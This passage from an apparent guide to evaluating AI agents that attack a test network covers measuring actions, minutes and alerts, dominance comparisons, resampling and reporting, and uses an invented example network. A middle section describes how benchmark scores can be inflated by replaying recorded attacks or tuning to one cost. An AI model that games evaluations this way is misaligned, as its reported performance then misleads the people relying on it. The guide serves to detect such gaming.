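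Each draw should take a whole run, with its outcome and all its measurements. If agent M takes X's route in one run and Y's in the other, evaluators who drew each measurement separately could combine the first run's 6 actions and 30 minutes with the second run's 2 alerts. The combined run would dominate X, Y and W, even though it never happened and no route on the network makes it possible.

Averaging each measure across runs before testing for dominance causes a related error. M averages 10 actions, 55 minutes and 7 alerts, which dominates W's 13, 70 and 7. But neither of M's runs dominates W's, since the first sets off 12 alerts and the second takes 80 minutes.

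*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when each order of calculation is right. Averaging first suits a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average costs. Judging each outcome first suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. The two orders agree if the exchange rate between costs is constant, but not if there is a limit on alerts, for example. With a limit of 8 alerts, M would pass on its average of 7, although half its runs set off 12. A network's owner faces individual intrusions, so evaluators writing for defenders should judge each run first. Someone who pays for hundreds of authorised tests can reasonably use the averages.

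To compare two agents, evaluators can pair every run of one with every run of the other, then subtract the share of pairs in which the second agent's run dominates from the share in which the first's does. *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018) uses this measure, which is a version of Cliff's delta. It is 0 for M against W. For M against V it is 0.5, because M's second run dominates V's run and M's first doesn't. The usual significance test for ranked data doesn't apply to dominance, but evaluators can get an interval by resampling runs. A failed run counts as worse than any successful one.

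Another useful number is the share of runs that stay within given limits on time and alerts. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024) calls this the empirical attainment function. All of W's runs finish within 75 minutes with at most 8 alerts, and none of M's do.

Resampling runs on fixed networks can show only whether one agent is better on those networks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) calculates its intervals this way, resampling complete sessions but keeping the tasks the same. To generalise to similar networks, evaluators have to resample the networks, then the runs within each one. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) found that a similar change made a large difference in simulated tests of agents that operate phone apps. When they resampled only the repeated attempts, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 17% of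 the time. Resampling the app's settings as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks too raised it to 95%. If there is only one network, as with Zero Energy, resampling cannot show how the agents would do on others.

Both agents should get the same resampled networks, as in the paired bootstrap of *RRSI* (2026). Suppose one agent has ratios of 1.2, 3.0 and 6.0 on three networks and another has 1.5, 3.75 and 7.5. The two sets overlap widely, but the second agent's ratio is 25% higher on each network.

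A bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs because it can only redraw results that have already occurred. If all 12 runs succeed, every redrawn set has a pass rate of 100%. For pass rates, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which still allows for a lower true rate.

For costs, *From Controlled to the Wild* recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs, along with Welch's t-test and Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. Suppose two agents average 40 and 50 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 10, so d is 1. The p-value is about 0.15 with five runs per agent and about 0.04 with ten. The difference is equally large either way, so a high p-value from five runs doesn't show that the agents are equally fast.

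### Networks with different cheapest costs

Even when two agents attack the same networks, the average ratio can hide where each one does better. Suppose agent J always takes 10 actions more than necessary, and agent L always takes 50% more. L does better on networks that require fewer than 20 actions, and J does better on those that require more.

| Cheapest route | J's actions | J's ratio | L's actions | L's ratio |
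|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 3.50 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.50 | 30 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 60 | 1.50 |
| All three | 94 | 2.08 (mean) | 96 | 1.50 (mean) |

L has the better mean ratio, but J uses fewer actions in total and is more efficient on the largest network. Evaluators should plot each agent's excess actions against C\*, the number of actions in the cheapest route. The difference C − C\* is the better summary when the line is flat, like J's, and the ratio is better when the line rises in proportion to C\*, like L's. If two agents' lines cross, evaluators should report where they cross instead of naming an overall winner.

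Networks also differ in how much a bad choice adds to the cost of a route. If every route costs nearly the same, even an agent that chooses at random will have a good ratio. Simple baselines show when this happens. Qian and colleagues used a greedy baseline, which takes the tool with the lowest average cost at each step. One of their ten models did worse than this baseline on every measure of its path. For the example network, the table gives the average ratio of an agent that picks one of the four routes at random and the ratio of a greedy agent that always takes the cheapest next step.

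| Cost | Random route | Greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Minutes | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| Alerts | 3.00 | 1.50 |

An agent can therefore get a perfect ratio for actions here without planning ahead. A perfect ratio for minutes is better evidence of planning, because the greedy agent turns off at A toward B to save ten minutes and ends up on W's route.

### Agents tuned to one cost

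An agent may do well because its developers optimised it for the published cost or for the test network itself. D'Oro and colleagues showed that this can take little skill. They recorded a leading model's successful attempts at computer tasks and wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. On a benchmark that always starts from the same state, the script succeeded in 71.1% of tasks and the model in 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script succeeded in 6.9% and the model in 45.7%.

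The cost ratio rewards replaying a recorded attack even more than a pass rate does, because a developer can record the cheapest of many successful runs. The replay needs no exploration, so it looks nearly optimal. Evaluators should keep the test networks private and vary which steps are cheap or possible, as well as the machine names. Qian and colleagues assign new random costs to every task for this reason. On the example network, evaluators could block the step from C to G and see whether an agent that always goes through C finds the route through A.

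Comparing related measures of resource use can show that an agent has been tuned to one of them. If a new version of an agent makes a third as many tool calls but runs just as many commands in the same time, its developers have probably only combined calls. Evaluators can also withhold one measure until the runs are over, although they shouldn't blame an agent for ignoring a measure that nobody mentioned.

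Automatic tuning adds its own randomness. *RRSI* describes a system that improves an agent's harness through repeated trials. A second tuning run from the same starting point produced a different harness, but the two harnesses' scores differed by at most 1.8 points on nine sets of tasks, less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Other methods may be less consistent, so a small lead after a single tuning run is weak evidence that one method is better.

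*From Controlled to the Wild* advises evaluators to report at least each run's total runtime and spending, and to track efficiency during the run. If an agent finds most weaknesses early, evaluators could lower the limit and save much of the time and money while missing few weaknesses. When an agent has a single goal, they can record every cost each time it reaches a new position. Suppose V reached B after 35 minutes and G after 120. The reference times for the two steps are 30 and 50 minutes, so V's execution factors are 35 ÷ 30 = 1.17 and 85 ÷ 50 = 1.70. Most of its excess time came after B, which the overall factor of 1.50 doesn't show. These records also let readers work out which runs would have passed under a different limit, so evaluators can't favour an agent by choosing the limit afterwards.

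### A completed report for the example network

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Graph | Version 1.0: 5 positions, 7 steps, 4 routes |
| Start and end | From S until the agent controls G |
| Instruction | "Reach G", with no cost mentioned |
| Prior access to the network | None |
| Source of the weights | Invented for illustration, one value per step |
| Cheapest route by actions | S, C, G: 4 actions |
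| Cheapest route by minutes | S, A, G: 30 minutes |
| Cheapest route by alerts | S, B, G: 2 alerts |
| Success rate | 1 of 1 for each agent (95% interval: 21% to 100%) |

Each cell for a cost gives the route factor times the execution factor.

| Agent | Actions | Minutes | Alerts | Frontier position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.50 × 1.00 | 1.00 × 1.00 | 6.00 × 1.00 | On the frontier |
| Y | 3.50 × 1.00 | 2.67 × 1.00 | 1.00 × 1.00 | On the frontier |
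| Z | 1.00 × 1.00 | 3.00 × 1.00 | 1.50 × 1.00 | On the frontier |
| W | 3.25 × 1.00 | 2.33 × 1.00 | 3.50 × 1.00 | On the frontier, but never cheapest at a fixed exchange rate |
| V | 3.50 × 1.50 | 2.67 × 1.50 | 1.00 × 3.00 | Dominated by Y and Z; frontier ratio 1.50 |

| Sensitivity check | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights for actions | Z's route is cheapest in 50% of combinations, X's in 30%, tied in 20% |
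| Weights for minutes | X's route is 40 minutes faster than the next |
| Weights for alerts | One more alert on Y's route would tie it with Z's |
| Minutes against alerts | X leads if an alert is worth less than 5 minutes, Y if it is worth more |
| Chance | Unknown, with one run per agent |
| Other instructions | Not tested |
| Supported conclusion | In these runs, Y and Z were more efficient than V on every cost. Every other comparison depends on which costs matter |
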